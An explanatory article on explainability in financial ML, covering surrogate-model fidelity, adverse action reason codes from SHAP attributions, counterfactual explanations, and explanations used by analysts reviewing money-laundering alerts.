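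Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured accuracy and fidelity separately on four financial datasets. They began with a model that is readable in principle, a single equation that multiplies the features together after raising each to a power:

$$z(x) = \alpha\, x_1^{\beta_1} x_2^{\beta_2} \cdots x_m^{\beta_m}.$$

A standard formula then converts $z$ into a probability of default or fraud. On one set of loans the equation had 42 features, so nobody could take it in at a glance. Lumadjeng and colleagues simplified it in four ways:

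- The pruned equation keeps only the features with the largest powers.
- The directional rule also replaces each remaining power with +1 or −1, so it records only whether a high value raises or lowers the risk.
- The scorecard asks whether each remaining feature is on the risky side of its median, and gives one to five points for each yes.
- The tally gives one point for each yes.

The table shows results for two of the datasets. Performance measures how well each version ranks actual defaults above other cases. A random ranking would score 0.10 on the first dataset and 0.22 on the second. Fidelity measures how closely a version's ranking matches the full equation's, from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones.

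| Version | Performance, loans | Fidelity, loans | Performance, credit default | Fidelity, credit default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.380 | 1.000 |
| Pruned equation | 0.885 | 0.846 | 0.377 | 0.820 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.568 | 0.381 | 0.744 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.206 | 0.303 | 0.375 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.196 | 0.334 | 0.530 |

On the credit default data, the directional rule predicts as well as the full equation but ranks about 13% of pairs of borrowers in the opposite order, ignoring ties. Pruning hardly reduces performance, and Lumadjeng and colleagues call it "nearly free", but the pruned version reverses about 8% of pairs on the loan data, which could matter to a borrower near the cutoff.

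They also worked out how to predict the directional rule's fidelity before testing it, using the original equation's powers and the correlations between features. On three datasets, the prediction was off by only 0.017 on average. It failed on the fourth, a set of online purchases, where many cases had tied scores.

The purchase data also show how simplification can change a model's meaning. One fitted equation gave the buyer's sex a power of 0.01, so switching the sex indicator changes $z$ by only about 7%, while the number of accounts sharing an internet address can change it almost 50-fold. But the scorecard gives every remaining feature at least one point. A purchase with both strong warning signs gets seven points and needs eight for a fraud flag, so the buyer's sex can decide the outcome. The tally requires all four conditions, so it never flags anyone whose sex indicator is 0. A compliance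 officer who read only the tally would conclude that the original model depended heavily on sex, although it barely used it.

The loan results apply to existing borrowers, not applicants, because the equation relies on facts such as interest received and time since the last payment. Lumadjeng and colleagues also surveyed 36 people, who found all the simplified rules easier to read than the pruned equation. Respondents from finance and risk chose the directional rule in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers mostly preferred points. The finance group had only 14 people, and no respondents saw how well each version performed.

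Each simplification of a readable equation removes a known part of it, so every loss can be measured. When a tree imitates a boosted ensemble, a validator has no comparable list of what was left out and has to rely mainly on fidelity, which is how closely the tree's predictions match the ensemble's.

### What 95% fidelity can hide

Suppose a model refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and a surrogate tree agrees with it 95% of the time. The 500 disagreements could be distributed like this:

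| | Surrogate refuses | Surrogate approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model refuses** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| **Model approves** | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| **Total** | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

The surrogate tree's fidelity is 98.9% among approved applicants but only 60% among refused ones, to whom the lender owes reasons. For 400 refused applicants, the tree's path ends in "approve", so it contains no reason for the refusal. A rule that approves everyone would have 90% fidelity without explaining anything, and the tree's fidelity is only five percentage points higher.

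Fidelity among the refused could be even lower. If the model refuses a share $q$ of applicants and overall fidelity is $F$, then fidelity among the refused can be as low as

$$1 - \frac{1-F}{q},$$

or zero if that is negative. With 95% fidelity and a refusal rate of 10%, the minimum is 50%. At a refusal rate of 5%, the surrogate could miss every refusal. A lender with a 10% refusal rate would need 99% overall fidelity to guarantee 90% among the refused.

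Validators can avoid this problem by reporting separate figures for refusals. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) uses precision and recall for this. In the example, the surrogate reproduces 60% of the model's refusals (recall), and the model shares 86% of the surrogate's refusals (precision).

Cohen's kappa corrects the overall figure for agreement that would occur by chance:

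$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.95. The expected agreement, $p_e$, is 0.844, which is how often the two would agree if they refused 10% and 7% of applicants independently of each other. Kappa is therefore 0.68, while the rule that approves everyone gets zero. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules inside large neural networks that make predictions from tables of data. It counts a surrogate as faithful only if kappa is at least 0.8, so the surrogate in this example would fail.

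Disagreements between the rules and the model can also cluster in cases that matter to a validator. *Forest-ORE* (2024), which selects rules from random forests, reports an average fidelity of 93%, but fidelity is 95% on cases the forest got right and 74% on cases it got wrong. A validator who uses the rules to explain the forest's mistakes would therefore be using them where they are least reliable.

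A surrogate can also imitate the estimated risk instead of the decision. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) measures this kind of fidelity with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. $R^2$ shows how close the surrogate is on average. An error of two percentage points hardly affects it but can move an applicant across a 20% cutoff.

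### The right decision for the wrong reason

Even a surrogate that scores well on all these measures may use the wrong feature. Suppose the model refuses exactly the 1,000 applicants who use a certain email provider, and the surrogate can use only conventional features such as age. Of those 1,000 applicants, 950 are under 25, as are 150 of the other 9,000. A surrogate with the single rule "refuse anyone under 25" differs from the model on only 200 of the 10,000 applicants. Its fidelity is 98% overall and 95% among the refused, and its kappa is 0.89.

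The rule would correctly alert a validator that the lender refuses most of its young applicants. But it is false as an account of how the model works, because the model might not have age as an input. A 40-year-old who uses the same email provider would be refused for a reason that the rule does not mention. More data of the same kind would not expose the error, because age and email provider would still be correlated. To find it, someone has to change only the email provider and see whether the decision changes. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* includes a similar test, in which a rule must keep matching the model after researchers neutralise the parts of the model that the rule does not name.

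Overlapping features also make surrogates unstable. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, trained one random forest on breast cancer data and then fitted a small tree to it 100 times, changing only the 1,000 made-up cases used to query the forest. The most common arrangement of questions appeared in 11 of the 100 trees. The trees switched between a cell nucleus's radius, perimeter and area, which carry nearly the same information. On data about breast X-rays, the most common arrangement appeared 44 times.

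Using more cases largely solves this. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker let the software generate up to 100,000 cases, the most common arrangement appeared in 94 trees on the first dataset and all 100 on the second. The software needs more cases when the gap between the best two trees is smaller, and about four times as many if the gap halves. But a stable tree can still be misleading. Even if it always tests the radius because that fits very slightly better, the forest may rely on all three measurements.

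A high fidelity score does not rule out this instability. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) fitted trees to a forest trained on simulated data with an almost tree-like structure. The trees' average agreement with the forest was about 95%, and it barely changed as the limit on made-up cases for each question in a tree rose from 10,000 to a million. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was a million.

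Two trees that split on different features can still give the same explanation if they sort applicants into the same groups. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* therefore checks stability by comparing the groups on fresh data. This suits a validator who wants to know which applicants the model treats alike, but it is not enough for a lender that must name the factor the model used.

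### Why higher fidelity needs more rules

A tree's size limits how closely it can follow an opaque model. *ReasonX* (2026) gives an example in which a tree with three levels of questions, and so at most eight endpoints, matches an XGBoost model's predictions 92.1% of the time. Adding levels would raise this figure but make the rules more complex. Each extra level can double the number of endpoints, so a tree with ten levels can have 1,024.

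Readers can easily follow one path through a large tree, but they will find it much harder to work out from hundreds of paths what generally happens to applicants with short credit histories. A global surrogate should answer that kind of question. Lumadjeng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's format and complexity can affect how accurately, quickly and confidently people use it.

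The trade-off between the number of rules and their fidelity depends heavily on which conditions the rules can use. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two methods of explaining models that classify items in a network. Both methods built trees with the same maximum depth but used different conditions. On the standard Cora dataset, the first method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while the second reached 78.6% with 318. On PubMed, the first reached 99.9% with 31 rules and the second 69.7% with 153.

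The same applies to lending. If a model refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, a tree that can split on the debt-to-income ratio needs only one split. A tree that can split only on debts and income separately has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a series of steps, and each step adds rules. Choosing good conditions in advance can therefore improve both readability and fidelity, provided whoever chooses them already has some idea of what the model does.

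Some developers fix the surrogate's size first and accept whatever fidelity results. *J-Miner* (2026), which explains language models trained to classify text, allows each rule at most five conditions from a list of 16 and picks the combination that best matches the model. These rules are short enough to read, but whether they are faithful enough to use depends on the model. A bank that sets a size limit therefore also needs to set a minimum fidelity and discard any surrogate that falls below it.

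### Describing the model or replacing it

A bank can keep the opaque model in production and use a surrogate tree only to describe it, or it can use the tree to make the decisions. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker point out that if the tree only describes another model, people need to get the same tree when they repeat the procedure. When the tree makes the decisions, the path through it is the true explanation of each one, even if chance partly determined the tree's structure.

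Their example of replacement is an 88-question screening test for severe depression. They trained a forest on 836 people's answers and fitted a tree to it. The tree asks each person at most five questions, and clinicians who use it know exactly how it reached its result. It disagrees with the forest for about one patient in ten.

In the lending example, replacing the model with the tree would change 500 decisions. The tree would approve 400 people whom the model refuses and refuse 100 whom it approves. The lender could then give reasons that match the decision process, because the tree would make the decisions. Fidelity to the old model would no longer matter. The lender would instead need to know whether the tree predicts repayment well, and whether a tree trained directly on repayment records, or another inherently interpretable model, would do better.

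A surrogate tree does not qualify for the exclusion for fixed rules in SR 26-2, even though the finished tree is just a set of such rules. The Federal Reserve limits the exclusion to rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind "their design or use". Software used statistical methods to choose the tree's questions and thresholds so that it would match a model trained on past loans. Rewriting the tree as if-then code doesn't change how the bank arrived at those thresholds.

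The bank has a somewhat better argument in the definition itself, which describes a model as a "complex quantitative method" that produces "quantitative estimates". A tree with eight endpoints that outputs only "approve" or "refuse" is arguably not complex, and its output is arguably not a quantitative estimate. The agencies don't say how simple a method must be to escape the definition. The argument is weaker if each endpoint also carries a default rate, which is a quantitative estimate, and weaker still if the tree decides a large share of the bank's lending.

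Winning that argument would gain the bank little, since SR 26-2 is unenforceable and Regulation B covers the tree's refusals either way. The agencies also expect banks to set suitable controls, through their own governance, for tools outside the definition. They warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, and the validator built the tree to describe another model, not to approve loans. The opaque model's validation does not cover the tree's decisions on the 500 applicants it treats differently, so the bank would have to test the tree against actual repayments before using it.

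## How attributions become the stated reasons for refusing credit

A lender that keeps its opaque model has to turn a long list of attributions into a few phrases for each refused applicant. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes how large US banks do this. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, developed it with banks in a working group convened under an OCC programme. The framework is a good guide to what banks consider sound practice, but it is not an audit of what they do.

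Every step involves a choice that can change the reasons. For example, the model puts the risk for the earlier applicant, who has high debts and a missed payment, at 70%. The risk would be 30% without the missed payment, 20% without the high debts and 10% with neither problem. If the applicant is compared with someone who has neither problem, the attribution gives 35 points to the debts and 25 to the missed payment.

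### Computing the attributions and choosing the reference case

Banks usually match the attribution method to the model. For boosted trees, many use interventional TreeSHAP. For neural networks, they tend to use Integrated Gradients, which moves all the features in small steps from the reference case's values to the applicant's and adds up how much of the change in score comes from each feature. It also gives 35 and 25 for this applicant. Some lenders used to fit a regression to imitate the opaque model and take their reasons from that. FinRegLab advises against this because such a proxy can't accurately measure how much each feature matters in the original model.

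The bank then needs a reference case to compare the applicant with. SHAP software often defaults to a random sample of the records used to develop the model, but many banks use approved applicants instead. Others use all applicants, or measure how far the applicant falls short of the best possible score. The commentary to Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant with those at or just above the pass mark or with the average applicant, and allows other methods that give similar results.

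A reference group of approved applicants changes with the cutoff. In the earlier example, a lender that refuses anyone above 35% approves 90 of the 100 applicants. At a cutoff of 25%, it approves 63, none of whom have high debts.

| Reference case | Points at a 35% cutoff | Points at a 25% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither problem | Debts 35, missed payment 25 | Debts 35, missed payment 25 |
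| All approved applicants | Debts 26, missed payment 27 | Debts 37, missed payment 21 |
| Approved applicants closest to the cutoff | Debts 0, missed payment 40 | Debts 50, missed payment 0 |

In the last two rows, the top reason changes when the lender tightens its cutoff, although the applicant and the model stay the same. FinRegLab notes that banks using the best possible score don't have to adjust their method when the cutoff moves. But as the first row shows, their reasons then don't reflect what the lender requires for approval.

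### Grouping and ranking the features

Models often contain many versions of the same fact, so most banks add up the attributions of related features. In FinRegLab's example, the four largest attributions for a refused applicant are all for late card payments, on bank and retail cards over 30 and 90 days. Without grouping, they would take up the whole notice. Grouping gives this list instead:

| Reason | Sum of Shapley values |
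|---|---|
| Late payments on credit cards | 0.7 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 0.2 |
| Large balances on unsecured credit | 0.1 |
| A recent bankruptcy | 0.1 |

The grouped list is more informative, but it depends on how the bank defines the groups. If the bank kept bank cards and retail cards separate, each would score 0.35 and take a place on the list. A notice limited to four reasons would then leave out either the unsecured balances or the bankruptcy.

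The order of the reasons can also depend on whether the bank adds up separate attributions or treats the group as a single feature. Suppose a lender gets debt ratios from two credit bureaus, and its model counts debts as high if either ratio is high. For an applicant with a missed payment and two high ratios, each ratio gets 15 points and the missed payment gets 30. Adding the ratios' points produces a tie, but treating the ratios as one feature gives 35 points to the debts and 25 to the missed payment. FinRegLab considers adding valid because Shapley values keep their meaning when summed. That is true of the total, but the joint calculation that Nair and colleagues recommend avoids testing combinations that real files may never contain, such as one high ratio and one low one.

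FinRegLab warns that correlation alone does not justify putting two features in the same group. Late payments and high card balances often go together, for example, but an applicant would need to check different records for each.

When ranking the groups, the bank should count only contributions that raised the applicant's risk, because a ranking by absolute size can put a feature that helped the applicant at the top. Some reasons don't depend on the ranking. If a bank automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years, the notice has to include the bankruptcy, regardless of how it affected the model's score.

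### Turning groups into phrases

Each feature normally maps to one reason code, so the stated reason can be wrong even when the attribution is right. Many models predict higher risk for both very low and very high credit use, so "credit usage too high" would be false for someone refused partly because they barely used their cards. Lenders can check whether low or high use counted against each applicant, create separate features for the two, or constrain the model so that higher use always raises the predicted risk. FinRegLab notes that this last option can make the model less accurate if very low use really is risky too.

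Reason codes also describe combinations of factors poorly. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk on a $200,000 balance than on a $50,000 one. If a notice lists late payments and the balance as separate reasons, the applicant can't tell from it that the combination led to the refusal. The applicant with high debts and a missed payment has the same problem, because 30 of their 60 points come from having both.

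The bank then cuts the list, usually to four or five reasons. This loses far more information if the model has 1,500 features than if it has 15. Regulation B doesn't set a minimum share of the applicant's extra risk that the listed reasons must explain, but a bank could limit the loss by checking that share itself. Four reasons that explain 90% of the extra risk are a better summary than four that explain 30%.

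More detailed wording can help some applicants but mislead others. "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" helps someone who has never been late on a mortgage to spot an error. But it may lead someone else to prioritize their mortgage over other debts, even though serious delinquencies on those would hurt their score just as much. Some banks therefore prefer "recent delinquencies on credit accounts". FinRegLab found that few of them test their wording on customers.

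### What the Stanford study found

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study FinRegLab ran with researchers at Stanford, provides the best public evidence on whether these tools pick the right features. The researchers tested tools from seven technology companies that sell to lenders, as well as free versions of SHAP and LIME. They used US credit bureau records on about 650,000 people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. Their four main models predicted serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a charged-off card debt within two years of opening an account. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features each, and an XGBoost model and a larger neural network used all 652. Four of the companies also supplied their own models.

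The researchers drew 3,000 applicants whose risk exceeded 10% according to the XGBoost model, and treated them as refused. The task was to identify, for each applicant and model, the four features that contributed most to the refusal. Five companies did this, and the researchers ran four free tools themselves. Four of the nine tools ranked features by how much they raised the SHAP score, two ranked them by absolute SHAP value, and three used LIME.

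Fidelity here means how reliably a tool identifies features that matter to the model's prediction. The researchers measured it in two ways:

- In the nearest-neighbour test, they found other applicants with very similar values on the four named features. If the model approved many of these neighbours, something besides the four features must have mattered.
- In the perturbation test, they changed the four features, mostly in the applicant's favour, and recorded how far the estimated risk fell.

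| Model | How the four features were chosen | Neighbours approved | Average change in risk | Applicants brought under the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost and larger neural network | SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| | LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| | At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | SHAP, largest positive values | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| | LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
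| | At random | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, the tools that used the largest positive SHAP values clearly did best, while LIME was only slightly better than chance. The two tools that ranked by absolute SHAP value fell in between, with 15% and 24% of neighbours approved. Two tools can therefore give reasons of very different quality from the same kind of attribution because they sort it differently. On the logistic regression, LIME did better in the perturbation test, probably because a local straight line suits that model.

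The nearest-neighbour test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the perturbation test, because a tool could pass it by naming features that only correlate with the ones the model relies on, as youth correlated with email provider in the earlier surrogate example. The perturbation test changes the model's inputs directly, so a tool cannot pass by naming features the model ignores. Blattner and colleagues had no known correct answer to compare with, so they say they can rank the tools against each other and against random choices but cannot confirm that any tool found the most important features.

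Good tools also often named different features. On the complex models, each pair of the four best tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four features, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. Sorting the features into 14 broader categories raised the overlap on the complex models to 2.25. Some increase was inevitable with so few categories, but the result supports the banks' practice of grouping features. Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the tool. The XGBoost model and the larger neural network were almost equally accurate, but when the same kind of tool was applied to both for the same applicant, the two lists of four features had only about 1.2 in common.

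The study did not test finished notices. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features, so nobody could map those features to reason codes. The models were also less refined than those lenders use. The results therefore show that some tools can supply good information for a notice, but not that banks preserve it when they group features and word the notice.

### How vendors use these results

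Vendors of Shapley-based reasons make stronger claims. Zest AI, which took part in the study, calls its methods "theoretically and empirically sound". It rejects LIME on the grounds that LIME explains a set of straight-line approximations instead of the model. It also points out that the best Shapley-based tool did equally well on simple and complex models, and that no other approach did better.

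That is correct for the nearest-neighbour test, where the best tool had 3% of neighbours approved in both cases. But in the perturbation test on the logistic regression, a version of LIME came first. The study also anonymised the companies' results, so a lender cannot tell from it how well Zest AI's own tool performed.

Zest AI has also published its own test, in which it replaces the features behind one of a refused applicant's stated reasons with values from approved borrowers and runs the model again. In its example, an applicant called Marie has a 58% risk of default, and "recent delinquencies" is the top reason. With an approved borrower's delinquency record, her risk falls to 27% and the reason drops off the list. Across the eight reasons Zest AI reports for one of its real models, the average score improvement ranged from 15% to 53%, and the reasons fell by 5 to 16 places.

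This test has an advantage over the Stanford one because it covers grouped reasons and changes related features together, but it is easy to pass. The listed reasons are based on features where the applicant did worse than approved borrowers, so substituting approved borrowers' values will usually improve the score. For the applicant with high debts and a missed payment, replacing either one cuts the risk by at least 40 points, so both reasons would pass in either order. The test cannot show that the lender left out a more important reason. FinRegLab recommends also replacing the values behind lower-ranked reasons and checking that this improves the score less, but Zest AI's published results cover only the stated reasons.

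Zest AI points out that lenders also use software to work out the reasons for simple models' decisions. Even for a logistic regression with a few dozen features, the lender still has to choose a reference case, group the features and decide where to cut off the list of reasons. A more readable model would remove doubts about the attribution itself, but not about the later steps.

### Counterfactual explanations

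A counterfactual explanation skips the ranking and states a change that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding this change by solving

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's actual data, $x'$ is an altered version, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the output the applicant needs, such as a risk just below the cutoff. The first term penalizes missing that output, and $d$ measures how much the data has changed. The software starts with a small $\lambda$, finds the best $x'$, and raises $\lambda$ until the model's output is close enough to the target. The result describes a similar applicant whom the lender would approve.

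The answer depends on how the software measures distance, because it has to compare years in a job with percentage points of debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\text{MAD}_j},$$

where $\text{MAD}_j$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $j$, a measure of how far people's values typically lie from the middle one. A change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences also favours changes to a few features, which are easier to explain than slight changes to dozens.

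The loan applicant from the three-tree example had debts of 45% of income and had been in their job for two years. Suppose that either cutting the debts to 40% or staying in the job for another year would get them the loan. If the median absolute deviation is 10 points for debts and four years for time in a job, the distances are 0.5 and 0.25, so the lender recommends waiting. If a lender's customers were mostly young, the deviation for time in a job might be only one year. The distance for waiting would then be 1, and the lender would recommend paying off debts. Neither calculation reflects that waiting takes only time, while paying off debts takes money the applicant may not have.

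Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual depends directly on the cutoff. For the applicant with a 70% risk, the possibilities are:

| Lender refuses above | Without the high debts (20% risk) | Without the missed payment (30% risk) | Attributions against someone with neither problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Approved | Approved | Debts 35, missed payment 25 |
| 25% | Approved | Refused | Debts 35, missed payment 25 |
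| 15% | Refused | Refused | Debts 35, missed payment 25 |

At a cutoff of 35%, fixing either problem is enough. At 25%, only fixing the debts works, and at 15% the applicant has to fix both. The attributions are identical in all three cases because they explain how the applicant differs from someone with neither problem, not what it takes to get approved. An applicant who read "excessive obligations; delinquent credit" could not tell which case applied to them.

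At 25%, a lender that gave only the counterfactual would mention the debts but not the missed payment, which accounts for 25 of the 60 points and is probably a principal reason under Regulation B. At 35%, the lender would have two correct counterfactuals and would have to pick one or report both.

### Changes a person can make

The smallest change that would get an applicant approved may be one they cannot make. Nobody can get younger, shorten their credit history or undo a real missed payment. Software can hold such features fixed or let them change in only one direction. Nair and colleagues suggest searching only among the features an applicant can change, which may produce a longer but more realistic route to approval.

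Software that changes one feature at a time can also get the benefit wrong. It will overestimate the benefit of paying off credit cards with a personal loan if it leaves out the new loan. It can underestimate the benefit if it leaves out features that would improve at the same time, such as average utilisation.

Blattner and colleagues tested how well companies could identify a few realistic changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each of the 3,000 refused applicants approved within a year. The companies knew which features could change over 12 months and how much they typically changed. Some searched by trial and error among the features with the highest SHAP values, and others used algorithms designed to find counterfactuals.

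The proposed changes would have got an average of 80% of applicants approved for the logistic regression and 36% for XGBoost. The most successful tool reached 98% for XGBoost, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant. The least successful proposed four changes per applicant and got 7% approved. About a quarter of all the changes proposed for XGBoost were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

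The researchers chose the refused applicants at random, so many were far above the 10% cutoff, and people who had just missed approval would probably have had easier routes to it. Still, the results suggest that there is often no short list of achievable changes when a model has hundreds of features, because each one contributes so little. Blattner and colleagues think broader groups of related features may offer a more plausible route.

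The reasons for a refusal were also a poor guide to the changes that would reverse it. For XGBoost, the reasons and the changes typically had one feature in common, and for 37% of applicants they had none. Two companies' routes to approval for the same person shared no features 88% of the time, although the researchers did not check whether the different features were closely related.

### Assumptions behind both kinds of reason

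Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that these two kinds of explanation are more alike than they seem. Both highlight a few features and withhold the rest, and their usefulness to the applicant depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Income is a single number in the model, but an applicant might raise it by getting a promotion, taking a second job or changing employers. Changing employers also resets their time in the job, which could cancel out the benefit of the higher income.

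Another assumption is that the spread of values in the data shows how hard different changes are to make. The choice between waiting a year and paying off debts depended entirely on this assumption. Better statistics would not solve the problem, because how hard it is to pay off a debt depends on facts about the applicant's life that the lender does not have.

Both kinds of explanation also leave out how features matter to applicants beyond the loan. Someone may have taken on debt to care for a relative, or may stay in a low-paid job because it fits around their children's school day. A change that is small in the model's terms could harm them more than the loan would help.

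Finally, the explanations assume that the model stays the same, that more of a favorable factor always helps, and that the only possible outcomes are approval and refusal. The first assumption matters for the applicant with a 70% risk. At a 35% cutoff, they might learn that they would have been approved without the missed payment. But if the lender lowered its cutoff to 25% before the missed payment dropped off their record, it would refuse them again.

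The second assumption fails in the earlier model of credit utilisation, which gave a 40% risk at 90% utilisation, 10% at 30% and 30% at zero. If the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%, an applicant who was told to cut utilisation from 90% to 30% but paid off the whole balance would still be refused. The third assumption fails whenever a lender charges riskier customers more, since the smallest change that gets an applicant approved may lead to the most expensive loan.

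These assumptions matter more for counterfactuals, which applicants can easily take as a promise. A list of principal reasons contains no promise, although many readers will treat it as advice. In either case, the lender has a lot of power over what the applicant learns, because several explanations may be correct and the lender can choose the one that suits it. For example, it can name high debts instead of an embarrassing feature such as the email provider.

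Barocas and colleagues see no easy way to limit this power. To recommend changes that suit the applicant, the lender would have to collect more information about the applicant's life or decide for them what is reasonable, even though the explanation is meant to respect their autonomy. Offering several counterfactuals would give the applicant more choice, but each one reveals something about the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

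### Errors, improvement and discrimination

According to FinRegLab's 2023 analysis, adverse action notices were originally meant to discourage discrimination, help people find errors, and teach them how to manage their finances. These aims sometimes require different kinds of explanation.

For finding errors, principal reasons are usually better than counterfactuals. Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to someone else. At a cutoff of 25%, the counterfactual mentions only the debts, so the applicant has no reason to check their payment record. The list of reasons includes the missed payment, which alerts them to the mistake. Narrowly worded reasons help most, but even they do not give the value the lender used. Someone told "excessive obligations" may agree that they owe a lot and never learn that the lender counted the same loan twice. Stating the recorded figure and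 its source would be a simple improvement and would reveal little about the model. Errors in features left off the list would still go unnoticed.

A counterfactual is in principle a better guide to improving an application because it takes the cutoff into account. It is most useful for someone who has only just missed approval under a fairly simple model. The Stanford results give little reason to expect a short, realistic list of changes for most people when the model is complex. A lender should at least test a recommendation by making the changes and their likely side effects in the applicant's data and running the model again. Broad reasons such as "recent delinquencies" can still help applicants learn good habits that other lenders would reward, but they don't show when to reapply.

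Neither kind of reason does much to help an individual detect discrimination. An applicant would need to know how the lender treated similar people from other groups, but a notice covers only one person. A strange reason might raise suspicion, but grouping can hide it under an ordinary phrase. Restricting counterfactuals to things people can change makes discrimination even harder to detect, because it removes features such as age from the explanation even if they determined the decision.

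Regulators or campaign groups with thousands of notices could look for patterns, such as one neighbourhood receiving a particular reason unusually often. But even knowing which features drive a disparity may not be enough to reduce it. Blattner and colleagues asked the companies which features contributed most to the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Dropping those few features made the models much less accurate without making them significantly fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models found better combinations of fairness and accuracy, and required no explanation of any individual refusal.

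## Explanations for analysts who review fraud and money-laundering alerts

An analyst who reviews a money-laundering alert gets the score, the attributions and the customer's whole file, whereas a refused borrower gets only a few phrases on a notice. The analyst has to decide whether the facts behind the score are suspicious.

### One alert, from score to audit file

Suppose a monitoring model gives a florist's business account a score of 91 out of 100, and the bank sends every account above 80 to its analysts. The screen shows the score and its three largest attributions:

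| Feature | This month | Usual | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits | 14 | 2 | +21 |
| Share of money leaving within 48 hours | 88% | 30% | +14 |
| Accounts paying in for the first time | 9 | 1 | +9 |

The analyst starts with the cash deposits, which have the largest attribution. They may be innocent, because the month includes Mother's Day, when florists take more cash. But most of the money goes straight out to a company that was registered three weeks ago, has no obvious connection with flowers and does not appear in the customer's file. The analyst escalates the alert, whereas someone who stopped after explaining the deposits would have closed it.

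In the United States, an authorized person or committee then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The federal rule, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers activity of at least $5,000. The bank must report such activity if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is evading reporting rules. It must also report activity that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is unusual for the customer, if it examines the facts and finds no reasonable explanation.

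A high score is not one of these grounds, and neither is a large attribution. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a model may well learn to penalise deposits just below that. But according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), deposits near the threshold do not by themselves require a SAR. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the threshold on purpose. (FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that receives the reports.)

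The bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when software flags it, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners share. The report's written narrative has to describe what makes the activity suspicious. A feature attribution such as "Money leaving within 48 hours, +14" would tell an investigator very little. Even so, *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* describes alert explanations designed to go directly into the narrative. This saves time, but an error in the explanation reaches the authorities unless the analyst catches it.

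The bank keeps the report and its supporting documents for five years. FFIEC defines supporting documents as all records that helped the bank decide to file, which would arguably include the attribution screen. The bank should save the screen as the analyst saw it, because recalculating the attributions later may produce different reasons.

Closed alerts can leave a much thinner record. Under FFIEC's examination procedures, examiners look for a process for documenting decisions not to file a suspicious activity report, but FinCEN and the banking agencies clarified in October 2025 that banks have no duty to document those decisions. If a bank does, a short statement is usually enough. An auditor who wants to know whether misleading explanations led analysts to close true alerts may therefore have no record to check.

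### Why the reasons stay inside the bank

US banks and their staff may not disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal its existence to the people involved. They must refuse even a subpoena, unless it comes from FinCEN, law enforcement or a banking agency. The absence of a report is confidential too, so a bank cannot reassure a worried customer that it has not filed one. The usual reason for the secrecy, given in Banking Exchange's *How serious is SAR confidentiality*, is that people who learn of a report can obstruct the investigation or move their money to another bank. The article describes a case in which each of two charges over leaked reports carried up to five years in prison.

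The bank is safest keeping the explanation confidential from the moment the alert appears. An attribution is not a suspicious activity report (SAR), and the customer can already see the underlying transactions on a bank statement. But a customer who learned that software had flagged payments to a particular company could easily guess that the bank had filed a SAR or might file one.

Federal law also protects banks from civil liability for filing a report and for not telling its subject. Supervisors review individual decisions only to a limited extent. The FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank's process works.

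### What differs from credit

A bank that files a suspicious activity report may never learn whether the customer was laundering money, whereas a lender eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid. The bank has no duty to find out, because confirming the crime is a job for law enforcement. A model trained on the bank's past filing decisions therefore learns to predict what analysts found suspicious. A faithful explanation of that model will seem plausible to analysts partly because it reflects their own habits.

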